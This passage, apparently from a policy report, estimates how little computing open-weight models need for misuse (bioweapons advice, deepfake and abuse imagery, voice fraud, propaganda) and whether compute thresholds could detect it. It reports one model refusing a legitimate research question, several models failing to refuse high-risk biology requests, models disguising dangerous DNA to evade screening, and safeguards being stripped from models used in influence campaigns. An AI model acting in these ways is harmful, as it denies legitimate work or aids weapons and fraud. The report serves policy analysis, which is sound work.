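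| vLLM, February 2026 | GB300 | DeepSeek | 180,000 | – |
| Lambda, 2026 | B200 | Kimi K3 | 597 | 149 |

(All speeds are for eight accelerators and exclude text from the cache.)

Software affects speed as much as the chips do. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that engineers had made DeepSeek's next large model run more than a hundred times faster on one AMD accelerator within about a month of its release, without changing the chip. An estimate in server-days may therefore be several times too high for a well-equipped expert and more than thirty times too low for an amateur with a larger model. Because an inefficient amateur uses more computing, a harm that needs little computing even at Lambda's speeds is very likely to go undetected.

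**Agents and the cache.** An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. At each step it usually receives the whole session again, so the same text counts as input dozens of times, but the server can take most of it from the cache. In tests of K3 on such work, CoreWeave, a cloud company, kept the share of input from the cache at 95 percent.

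Caching can greatly reduce server time. For an agent that uses 95 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens, the reference server would need 55 minutes without a cache, but only 8 minutes if 95 percent of the input came from the cache and took negligible time. Caching also inflates some published speeds. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests accelerators, measured up to 97,619 tokens a second on a single B300 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its test replays coding agents' sessions and counts the cached text.

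**Money and electricity.** At the rental prices above, a server-day costs $384 on H100s and $816 on B300s. Shan and colleagues put the power for one B200 at 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other overhead, so a server with eight of them uses about 417 kilowatt-hours a day.

### Trading speed for time

A number of server-days does not determine how many servers run at once. The number of machines depends on the deadline, while the rent and the electricity come to about the same either way:

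servers needed = server-days ÷ days available

A user would have to generate 64 billion tokens to keep fifty reference servers busy for one day, which is roughly the lowest reporting threshold in force. The user could generate the same text on one server in fifty days and never come near the threshold. The user could also finish in one day by renting ten servers from each of five companies, and no provider would see more than ten.

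An operator can't always make do with fewer machines by taking longer. Propaganda about an election is useless after the vote, and a software flaw may be fixed while the attacker is still working on it. An activity that has to keep up with events, such as reading messages as people send them, needs a minimum number of machines no matter how patient the operator is. A long campaign also gives victims more time to complain and accomplices more time to talk, though these risks don't depend on how much computing it uses.

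There is also a limit on speed. Puri found that most of the campaigns in the study were easy to divide among several chips, because one post does not depend on another, but a single chain of reasoning cannot be split this way. If an agent has to write 10 million tokens one after another, K3 needs 23.5 hours at 118 tokens a second, or 7.5 hours with speculative decoding. Adding servers would not shorten that time unless the attacker can find parts of the task that different agents can do independently.

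### Estimating tokens from human working time

The number of tokens needed for emails or posts is easy to work out by multiplying the number of messages by their length. The number is much harder to work out for an agent that breaks into a network or writes a program, because the agent reads files, runs commands, makes mistakes and starts again.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, published a way to estimate the tokens such tasks need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* covers 211 software tasks from the evaluation group METR and 78 of the institute's own hacking exercises. For each task, the researchers took the smallest number of tokens with which any tested agent had solved it, and compared that with the time a skilled person would need. They found a power law:

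tokens = constant × (human time)^k, with k between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if k is 1.0, and about 1.6 times as many if k is 0.7. AISI also gives round numbers: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's.

The round numbers do not fit the formula. A working week of 40 hours is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so with an exponent of 1.0 a week's work would need 2,400 times as many tokens. That would raise the count from thousands to millions, or at most tens of millions. Going from a thousand tokens to a billion would require an exponent of about 1.8. Perhaps the researchers fitted human time as a power of tokens, in which case an exponent of 0.7 would raise the count from thousands to tens or hundreds of millions, which is closer to the round numbers. Or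 the round numbers may describe ordinary runs, which use more tokens than those that use the fewest. AISI had not yet published the detailed analysis.

Two other results in the same article suggest a range. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. At that rate, a 40-hour week of work would take 60 million tokens. In a test by Epoch AI, a model used up to a billion tokens on a program that would have taken an engineer weeks.

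If four-fifths of the tokens are input and none come from the cache, the reference server would need 38 minutes for 60 million tokens and just under 11 hours for a billion. Even at Lambda's speeds, two servers would process a billion tokens in less than eight days. Whichever estimate is right, a week of one skilled person's work therefore takes far too little computing to stand out. The computing would be conspicuous by its size only if it did the equivalent of thousands of people's work.

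The relation is less useful for predicting a particular task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examines 500 software tasks that human experts sorted by difficulty. The experts' ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 with the number of tokens agents used, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

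The two findings are compatible. Most of the 500 tasks would take a person between a few minutes and a few hours, and differences between individual tasks can hide the trend within such a narrow range. AISI's tasks cover a much wider range, and it used the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, which removes much of the waste. The power law can therefore help distinguish a job that needs a million tokens from one that needs a billion, but not one that needs two million from one that needs five million.

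AISI also notes that it tested the relation only on software and hacking, that the variation around the trend is large, and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The method also leaves out every task that no agent solved. Extra computing helped most where agents could check their own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it crashed. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. There is little reason to expect the power law to hold for persuading voters, since an agent cannot quickly find out whether it has changed anyone's mind.

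An attacker may also need many attempts. AISI's figures come from the cheapest run that worked, and somebody attacking a new target does not know in advance which run that will be. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, then on average

total tokens = tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

With 10 million tokens per attempt and a 2 percent chance of success, the attacker should expect to use 500 million tokens, or a little over five hours on the reference server. Several servers can make attempts at the same time, so adding servers here brings the result sooner. But the attacker also has to recognise the attempt that worked. An attacker can see at once whether a program has opened a locked system, whereas someone with fifty recipes for a poison would have to test them.

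## Harms that need only a few answers: weapons advice and fake images

Someone who wants to make a poison has to learn how to do it only once, and someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only one convincing picture. Harms like these are the usual reason for doubting that authorities could catch the misuse of open-weight models by watching computing. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some serious harms depend on one person obtaining or understanding something.
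2. The exchange with a model that provides it is short.
3. A short exchange runs on modest hardware.
4. The computing therefore gives an authority no warning.

The first premise is plainly true for fake images, because the image itself causes the harm. For weapons, it is the most doubtful of the four premises, because researchers disagree about how much a model's advice helps someone who must then do the laboratory work. The length of the exchange and the hardware it needs are easier to check.

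### A year of daily questions

Suppose that a few answers are not enough and somebody asks a model for help every day for a year. At 50,000 tokens a day, the person and the model would exchange about as many words as there are in a short novel, every day. That adds up to 18.25 million tokens. Even if the model wrote all of them, the reference server would need only

18,250,000 ÷ 14,800 = 1,233 seconds, or about 21 minutes

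A lone user who asks one question at a time would wait longer. At its single-user speed of 118 tokens a second, Kimi K3 would take seven minutes a day to answer, or 43 hours over the year. Renting a B300 server for an hour every day would cost about $12,400 a year at the retail price, which is a lot for most individuals but would give a cloud company no reason to examine the account closely. The lowest reporting threshold in force is roughly fifty servers, and the estimate of 21 minutes would have to be about 3,500 times too low for the year's work to fill that many for a single day.

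People use much less than this in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recorded how novices used large language models (LLMs) during eight weeks of laboratory work. The novices sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. The reference server could generate that many tokens in 95 seconds.

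A question that requires research takes more computing, because the model has to find papers and read them. The blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models a legitimate research question about preparing clinical samples. DeepSeek V4 Pro took three and a half minutes and cost five cents. Kimi K3, on its highest setting, took 27 minutes and cost 99 cents. Quick gave both reports 85 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 75 percent, while the newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question scored by one judge is not enough to establish which model is best, but the prices give a rough idea of the computing involved. At $4.25 per accelerator-hour, five cents pays for 42 seconds on one chip and 99 cents pays for 14 minutes.

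The hardware can be modest too, although the best open-weight models need a server. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model, Beam, with twelve others on 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that wrote the test, reports that a score of 31 percent beats the median expert. All thirteen models scored higher than that, between 48 and 61 percent. One of them was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose 120 billion parameters take up about 60 gigabytes at half a byte each, so it fits on a single data-centre accelerator.

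Most of these models often fail to refuse dangerous questions, even before anyone tampers with them. Reflection AI also gave them 398 high-risk biology requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse. Beam refused 65 percent, and ten of the thirteen models refused 36 percent or fewer. *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that other people have already published versions of popular models with the refusals removed, so a user who meets a refusal does not need to train it away.

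### How much the advice helps

Uplift is how much access to a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The largest laboratory test of uplift is the trial by Hong and colleagues, which ran from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The participants worked without guidance over 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence.

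The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not significant. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69 percent, compared with 55 percent without it), but chance could also explain that gap. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

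So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

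A common explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people get only from doing it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another cause in the participants' chats and notebooks. One task began with choosing which pieces of DNA to use from a supplied set, which required no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 participants with AI as having chosen correctly because the right pieces were among those they requested. But the notebooks showed that 27 people had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

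The models had often given the wrong advice, and according to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The figure of 41 percent may overstate what the rest of the group could have achieved, since people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, it suggests that better models could raise success rates without anyone improving their manual skills. Scientists at SecureBio go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026), arguing that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. They base this on their own laboratory experience, and no trial has yet tested it with current models.

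Models help with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The models often did better still when working alone. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials with mixed results. Two from 2024 found no significant uplift, while a later one found a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4.

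There is much less evidence on open-weight models. Reflection AI recruited 20 people without scientific training and gave each five hours to plan, on paper, the reconstruction of a virus from a past pandemic. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored nine of the Beam plans and eight of the K3 plans at zero. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial could not establish that because it had no group working without a model. One K3 user scored 56 points, about 85 percent of that group's total. The company treated this person as an outlier, but how they scored so high matters to anyone worried about rare attackers.

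It may also be better to test people with basic university training than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they could gain more, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. For chemical weapons, Reflection AI reports only a multiple-choice test of relevant knowledge. The thirteen models scored between 59 and 78 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A model can pass such a test and still be no use to someone trying to make a weapon.

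The computing would be equally hard to detect whether models help a little or a lot. More people will succeed if models help a lot, but those who try will use only a few million tokens either way. The amount of help would affect detection only if getting more help required far heavier use. Hong and colleagues checked this for the cell-growing task and found that heavier users were not clearly more successful, although the estimate was imprecise. Letting a model reason for longer may improve its answers in a few tasks, but it would have to multiply the computing by thousands before a provider saw anything unusual.

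### Models that design molecules

Chat models explain things that people already know, but other models propose new molecules or proteins, and even this can take little computing power. In the best-known demonstration, researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery model so that it looked for toxic compounds instead of avoiding them. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that the model produced 40,000 candidates in six hours. Even if it had occupied a whole eight-accelerator server, that would be a quarter of a server-day. At the same rate, it would produce a million candidates in just over six days.

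Training a design model takes more computing power than using one, but still little by the standards of AI regulation. On modern hardware at the utilization of a large training run, the protein model AlphaFold 2 would take at most about 675 server-days to train, or two weeks on fifty servers. A provider could notice a new customer doing that, although drug companies and universities run similar jobs. A person who downloads a finished model doesn't need to train one.

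General models can also do some design work with the right software. Reflection AI tested thirteen models as agents on ten computer exercises in preparing DNA sequences for manufacture, without making any DNA. Each model had three tries at each exercise, with a limit of two and a half hours per try. Eleven of the models solved every exercise at least once.

A project that tested every candidate in detailed simulations could use much more computing, and might keep many servers busy for weeks. To turn the resulting list into a weapon, someone would still have to make the substances and find out which ones work, and extra computing saves little of that labour. MIT Technology Review reports that many scientists consider the existing safeguards sufficient, despite warnings from AI companies. Design models let a small computer suggest a wider range of substances, but they do not make its user much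 easier to detect through computing use.

### Images and voices made at home

A fake sexual image harms its victim as soon as it circulates, and making one takes no laboratory or special skill. Image generators are also much smaller than the best language models. People adapt them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on file to depict a particular person or style and leaves the original model unchanged.

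*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 files on two popular download sites that appeared intended for generating images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 files examined more closely, 96 percent depicted women. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a file took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a high-end gaming card has.

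Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they judged each file's purpose by its name, description and tags. Download counts do not show how many people used a file or how many pictures they made. These gaps make the extent of the abuse uncertain, but they hardly affect the question of detection, because fifteen minutes on a gaming card uses less electricity than boiling a few kettles of water.

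Child abuse imagery follows the same pattern. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that has legal permission to examine such material and works to have it removed from the internet. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that offenders can make the add-on files on ordinary consumer computers and then use them entirely offline, which makes detection exceptionally difficult. IWF analysts identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that they also found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These counts partly reflect where the analysts looked, and they exclude images that never left an offender's computer.

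Cloning a voice also takes little computing power. A small open-weight model on a home computer can produce a message in someone's voice from a short recording of them speaking. A caller may need only one such message to defraud a frightened relative or a company's accountant. A fraud ring that makes thousands of these calls uses more computing power in total, but each recording is still a small job for one chip.

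### When one service works for many customers

Many people who want such images pay someone else to run a model, and that operator's machines have to serve every customer. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes subscription platforms that offered users a choice of AI models of children, some clearly based on known victims. Each image takes as little computing power as it would at home, but the operator's total might be large enough to detect.

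The size of the total depends mostly on whether the service makes still images or video. Hawkins and colleagues cite a deepfake pornography site with up to 17 million hits a month. Suppose that a generating service had the same traffic and made one image for every hit, and that each image took ten seconds on one accelerator. Over a 30-day month of 2,592,000 seconds, it would need

17,000,000 × 10 ÷ 2,592,000 = 66 accelerators, or about eight servers

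The operator would need more servers than that in practice, because demand varies over the day. But even twice as many would be far fewer than the fifty at the lowest reporting threshold.

For video, the service would need about 390 accelerators, or 49 servers, if a short clip took ten minutes on one accelerator and one hit in ten produced a clip. Both inputs are assumptions, and a faster model would need fewer accelerators. Even so, a popular video service could grow large enough that a cloud provider would treat it as a major customer and might check who owned it.

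The provider would still not know what the service was for, and an operator could avoid its attention by buying images from another company's hosted model. But once somebody complains, the provider can trace the website to an account. Shutting down that account stops the supply to every customer at once, which is not possible when thousands of people run the same model at home.

A commercial service also needs a website or channel where customers can find it, and a way to take their money. Within minutes of visiting the site, an investigator learns the service's purpose, which no measurement of its servers could reveal. A pooled service's computing is therefore more useful for measuring the service's size and cutting it off than for discovering it.

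### What an investigator could notice instead

Someone with a plan for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not require them to buy materials, so their trial skipped the stages that outsiders would be most likely to notice. Suppliers can ask why a private customer wants specialised equipment, and sellers of dangerous chemicals can report unusual orders. These checks also raise false alarms, because schools, hobbyists and small companies buy such things too. But far fewer people order the ingredients of a weapon than own a graphics card, so such an order is stronger evidence of a threat than owning a card is.

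Companies that make DNA to order are a particularly good place to check, because they can compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is before sending anything. AI may weaken this check too. Reflection AI tested whether models could disguise a dangerous sequence so that screening software would miss it. Three of the thirteen models tested also marked the results. The best model, Kimi K3, got 46 percent of the available marks. Nobody placed an order, so the score doesn't measure how often a model would succeed against real companies, whose screening may be better than the software in the test. The result is still a reason for those companies to improve their screening and to check the customer as well as the sequence.

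Fake images become visible when people share them, and victims are often the first to know. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a report in *The Guardian*, gives figures from a British service that children can ask to have sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports from children who believed that someone had faked or altered the images, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Websites can recognise copies of images that analysts have already identified, but this matching misses newly generated ones.

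Investigators can also look for the add-on files, because their makers have to publish them somewhere. Most of the deepfake files that Hawkins and colleagues found were on one site, Civitai, whose rules already prohibited sexual images of real people. Removing the files there would make them harder to find. On one dark-web forum, IWF analysts counted 202 models for making abuse images, some trained to depict identified victims.

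Police can then start with the people who share such material. LBC, a British radio station, quotes law enforcement as saying that officers arrest nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse, whether or not it involves AI. InternetUA reports that British law now also bans adapting a model to make such images or sharing one, and that developing one carries up to five years in prison. Officers who seize a computer can therefore bring a charge over the model on its disk, even if they never learn how many images it made.

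## Mass persuasion and fraud

Propaganda and fraud depend on reaching many people, so they would seem to need many machines running for a long time. This fits Sastry and colleagues' view that a model's impact tends to grow with the computing power used to run it. If these harms do need that much computing power, an authority that could not detect one faked photograph might still detect a campaign to sway an election.

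Most of the campaigns that researchers have documented would need too little computing power to be detected that way. A social media post is a few dozen tokens long, and one server can generate a million of them in an hour or two. An operation would need a conspicuous amount of computing power only if it held long personal conversations with many millions of people, and it is doubtful whether anyone could get that many people to talk.

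### The cost of a fake post

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated how much money a language model would save a propagandist. Press reports on Russian "troll farms", where staff write posts under false names, suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, or an average of 44 cents a post. Musser estimated that the computing for a model-written post costs about one cent.

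Musser expected that a person would still check each post before it went out. The cost is then

cost per usable post = (checking cost + computing cost) ÷ share of outputs that are usable

Suppose someone can check posts six times as fast as they could write them, and half of the model's posts are usable. If each post costs 7.3 cents to check and 1 cent to generate, each usable post costs (7.3 + 1) ÷ 0.5, or about 17 cents, which is more than 60 percent less than writing it by hand. Computing accounts for only 2 of those 17 cents. Musser tried many combinations of these values and found that, on average, a model began to save money once a quarter of its output was usable. A very reliable model could cut the cost of writing by up to 70 percent.

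Computing has become much cheaper since then. A campaign of ten million posts would cost $4.4 million to write by hand at Musser's average. Campaigns of that size are realistic for a state. Musser estimated from Twitter's incomplete data releases up to 2021 that accounts linked to Serbia had posted about 17 million times in total, as had accounts linked to Saudi Arabia. At 40 tokens a post, the campaign would come to 400 million tokens, which the reference server could write in seven and a half hours for about $120 in rent. A propagandist who adopts a model therefore saves on staff and has little reason to worry about the cost of computing.

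Musser noted that maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

### Past campaigns simulated on one chip

Puri started from the hardware instead, and asked how fast a machine would have to be to repeat four kinds of attack.

| Attack | Historical case | What the model had to produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union | 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens | 15 to 30 days |
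| Spear-phishing (deceptive emails aimed at particular people) | Fraudsters who posed as employees of Ubiquiti Networks in 2015 and cost the company over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 emails of 100 to 500 tokens, and two images | 15 to 30 days |
| Voice cloning | Phone calls in the voice of someone the victim knows | One spoken reply of 10 to 30 tokens | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Deepfakes | DeepNude, a program from 2019 that made fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |

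Puri measured the arithmetic and memory transfers for these tasks on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Puri then divided each campaign's total by its duration to get the speed the attacker's hardware would need. This speed was a range because some inputs, such as the size of the model, were uncertain. Puri multiplied the top of each range by ten to allow for work the simulation had left out, such as looking up facts about the victims, and divided the bottom by ten to allow for more efficient software.

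Ten V100s exceeded the upper end of every range. An attacker could buy that many on eBay for a few thousand dollars, according to Puri, and together they do no more arithmetic than a few H100s. A single V100 covered much of each range, as did the M2 Ultra, a chip that Apple puts in desktop computers.

The posts and emails need so little computing power because the attackers had weeks to send them. At 75 tokens each, 65,000 posts total 4.9 million tokens. The reference server could write them in five and a half minutes, and a machine that spread the work over two weeks would have to write only four tokens a second, about as fast as people read. Researching the victims would take longer than writing to them. If a model read 50,000 tokens about each of a thousand employees, the reference server would need another 26 minutes.

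A phone call is harder, because the victim expects an answer at once. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes. To write 30 tokens in two seconds for one call, a V100 chip has to read the whole model from memory fifteen times a second, which uses all of its memory bandwidth. Puri simulated one call at a time, so the result does not cover a fraud ring making a thousand calls at once. But simultaneous calls can share each read of the model. At 15 tokens a second per call, the reference server could write the replies for nearly a thousand simultaneous calls. Recognising the victims' speech and producing the cloned voices would take additional computing power, though the models for those jobs are usually much smaller.

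#### Comparison with ordinary business

Puri also asked whether a government could lower its computing thresholds enough to catch such campaigns, and for comparison estimated how much computing five legitimate uses of AI took. Puri concluded that each of the five used more than any of the campaigns, but the paper's own inputs do not support this for the disinformation network. By the FLOP formula, generating 50,000 posts of 50 tokens with a 2-billion-parameter model takes 10^16 operations, and generating 100,000 posts of 100 tokens with a 30-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 10^17.

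| Activity | Operations |
|---|---|
| A day of transcribing calls at a 20-person call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| A day of screening email for phishing at a company of 1,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| The disinformation network, whole campaign | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Four hours of recognising objects in a self-driving car | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
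| Training an advertising recommender once | 10^18 to 10^19 |

The call centre and the email filter used less computing power than even the smallest version of the campaign. Puri's practical point still holds after the correction, because a threshold low enough to catch the campaign would also catch a biology laboratory and an advertising company. Even at the upper end of its range, the campaign's computing use is about 17 million times smaller than the European Union's training threshold of 10^25 operations.

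Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns, but expects that they soon will be able to, if they can't already. Among more than 5,000 open-weight models on a public leaderboard, the size needed to reach one middling score fell about tenfold in a year. Puri also says that such scores can overstate a model's ability. Operators who have already run small models provide better evidence.

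### Operators who run their own models

CopyCop is a Russian network of websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, counts more than 300 sites that the network set up in the first nine months of that year. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from Russian military intelligence. Most of the articles are real news stories that a language model has rewritten with a slant against Ukraine.

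Recorded Future judged that the model was probably one of two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that other people had altered to remove refusals. The evidence is circumstantial but consistent. Dougan had publicly complained that Western models were biased and had mentioned using an "uncensored" Llama. During an interview he gave to French television, his screen showed a script that called Ollama, a free program for running models at home. Some articles also contained model output about its instructions, including a knowledge cutoff date that roughly matches Llama 3's.

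At half a byte per parameter, such a model takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Recorded Future does not give the number of articles. If each of 300 sites published 20 a day, and the model read 1,000 tokens and wrote 1,000 for each article, the reference server would produce a day's articles in about ten minutes.

The small model may have made the network easier to spot, though. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future thinks this is why CopyCop kept publishing model output about rewriting a text. A better model would produce fewer of these errors and still need only one server.

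In 2026 operators began to hand more of the work to AI agents. ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) carries a New York Times investigation into campaigns by the Chinese and Iranian states and by two Israeli companies. The operators used Chinese open-weight models to run hundreds of agents that opened fake accounts, wrote posts and coordinated them with little human help. In most cases the operators had switched off the models' safeguards. American officials told the newspaper that the campaigns were crude, but were among the first in which agents running on Chinese models handled every stage.

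One of the companies, IntelEye, used DeepSeek to comment on the coming Israeli election, both for and against Prime Minister Netanyahu. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, only about 1,000 of which worked, and that the agents had not been very successful at drawing attention. *NYT*, the Jerusalem Post's summary of the same investigation, also reports that Sellek said the work was defensive research and that the company does not run influence campaigns.

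Agents use far more computing power than a program that only writes posts, because they have to read web pages and work out what to click. If 1,000 accounts each make 50 comments a day and an agent reads 20,000 tokens for each comment, the agents read a billion tokens a day. That is about a hundred times a generous estimate for the text of the comments, but the reference server could process all those tokens in under nine hours. Replacing a troll farm's staff with agents therefore takes about one server, even without caching.

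#### Why some still use the companies' own services

Many propagandists and fraudsters have used commercial AI services instead of hosting their own models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that the company banned in the first half of 2026. One group had spread claims that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users.

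Musser's cost model offers a reason. A banned propagandist loses perhaps an hour making a new account, which Musser valued at $6.84 on average. The occasional ban may be worth it as long as the company's model is better than a free open-weight model. Musser calculated that if an open-weight model was 90 percent as reliable as the hosted one, a propagandist would give up on the hosted model once the company caught about one output in 500. Monitoring would then have added less than $250,000 to the propagandist's costs across ten million posts. Open-weight models are now much closer to the best hosted ones than they were in 2023, so monitoring deters even less. It still reveals what careless operators are doing, which the records of a rented server would not.

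### From posts to conversations

Consider an operator who publishes a million posts of 100 tokens every day. In seventeen days they would match everything Musser attributed to Serbia over several years. The reference server writes 14,800 tokens a second, so the daily writing takes

1,000,000 × 100 ÷ 14,800 = 6,757 seconds, or just under two hours

If the model also reads 500 tokens before each post, such as the comment it is answering, that adds 4.3 hours, and the server is still idle for most of the day. An amateur running Kimi K3 at the speeds Lambda measured would need about eight servers, well below the fifty that would reach the lowest reporting threshold in force.

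Now suppose that the operator wants a daily conversation with each of 50 million people, and that the model writes 5,000 tokens to each. That is about as many words as someone says in half an hour of steady talking. One server can write 1.28 billion tokens a day, so the operator needs

50,000,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,280,000,000 = 195 servers

or about 200 before counting input. How much the input adds depends on the cache. Suppose that each conversation has ten turns, in which the person writes 100 tokens and the model 500. If the servers keep every conversation in the cache, they have to read only what the people write, and 18 more servers are enough. If they read the whole conversation again at every turn, they need about 500 more.

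Conversations also have to happen when people are awake and free, so the operator cannot postpone the work until night. If half of the day's conversation falls within four hours, the operator needs three times as many servers during those hours as it would if the conversation were spread evenly over 24 hours.

| Operation | Output tokens a day | Reference servers |
|---|---|---|
| A million posts of 100 tokens | 100 million | 0.08 |
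| Fraudulent conversations with 100,000 people | 500 million | 0.4 |
| Conversations with 13 million people | 64 billion | 50 |
| Conversations with 24 million people | 122 billion | 95 |
| Conversations with 50 million people | 250 billion | 195 |

(Each conversation has 5,000 output tokens. Input and peak hours would raise all the figures.)

The computing becomes large enough to notice at around 50 to 100 servers. A site with 50 servers would draw enough power to come under the European reporting rule, and a Chinese company's use of 95 would come under the American rule on remote access. An operator who only publishes posts will not need that many, because 50 servers could write 640 million posts a day, nearly two for every person in the United States. An operator who holds conversations would need 50 servers to reach about 13 million people.

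The largest operation in the table would draw about two megawatts, excluding cooling, and cost $75,000 a day to rent. A cloud company would probably check who owned a customer that large, but a business selling a chatbot for lonely people would look the same and is far more common than a propaganda service. The operator could also split the conversations among several cloud companies.

Fraud needs little computing power. A ring that held daily conversations with 100,000 victims of romance or investment scams would use one server for less than half of each day. It would run out of bank accounts to receive the money long before it reached millions of people.

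### Whether conversations persuade more people

An authority might accept failing to detect the posts if the conversations were the main danger. Whether they are depends on whether the extra computing makes them more persuasive, and the evidence on that is limited.

Using a larger model does not seem to make single messages much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), cited by Puri, found that open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on political issues than a human comparison group, and many larger models did no better. A model with 8 billion parameters does about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as the reference model. If its speed rose in proportion, about forty servers could write the 50 million conversations. That would put the operation just below the lowest threshold, before counting the extra computing needed to process input and handle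 peak hours. However, a small model might do worse over a long conversation, where its replies have to stay in character and fit what the person said earlier.

Models can also persuade people at least as well as humans do. In studies that Puri cites, Claude 3.5 wrote phishing emails as effective as those of human experts, and changed people's beliefs and behaviour more effectively than humans who had an incentive to succeed. Users have since rated several open-weight models with fewer than 32 billion parameters above it. The studies compared a model with people, and did not measure how much an operator would gain by holding a conversation instead of sending one good message.

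Writing everyone a tailored message would take much less computing power than having a conversation with each of them. If the model read 2,000 tokens about each of 50 million people and wrote each of them one 100-token message, the job would take 40 server-days, or four days on ten servers.

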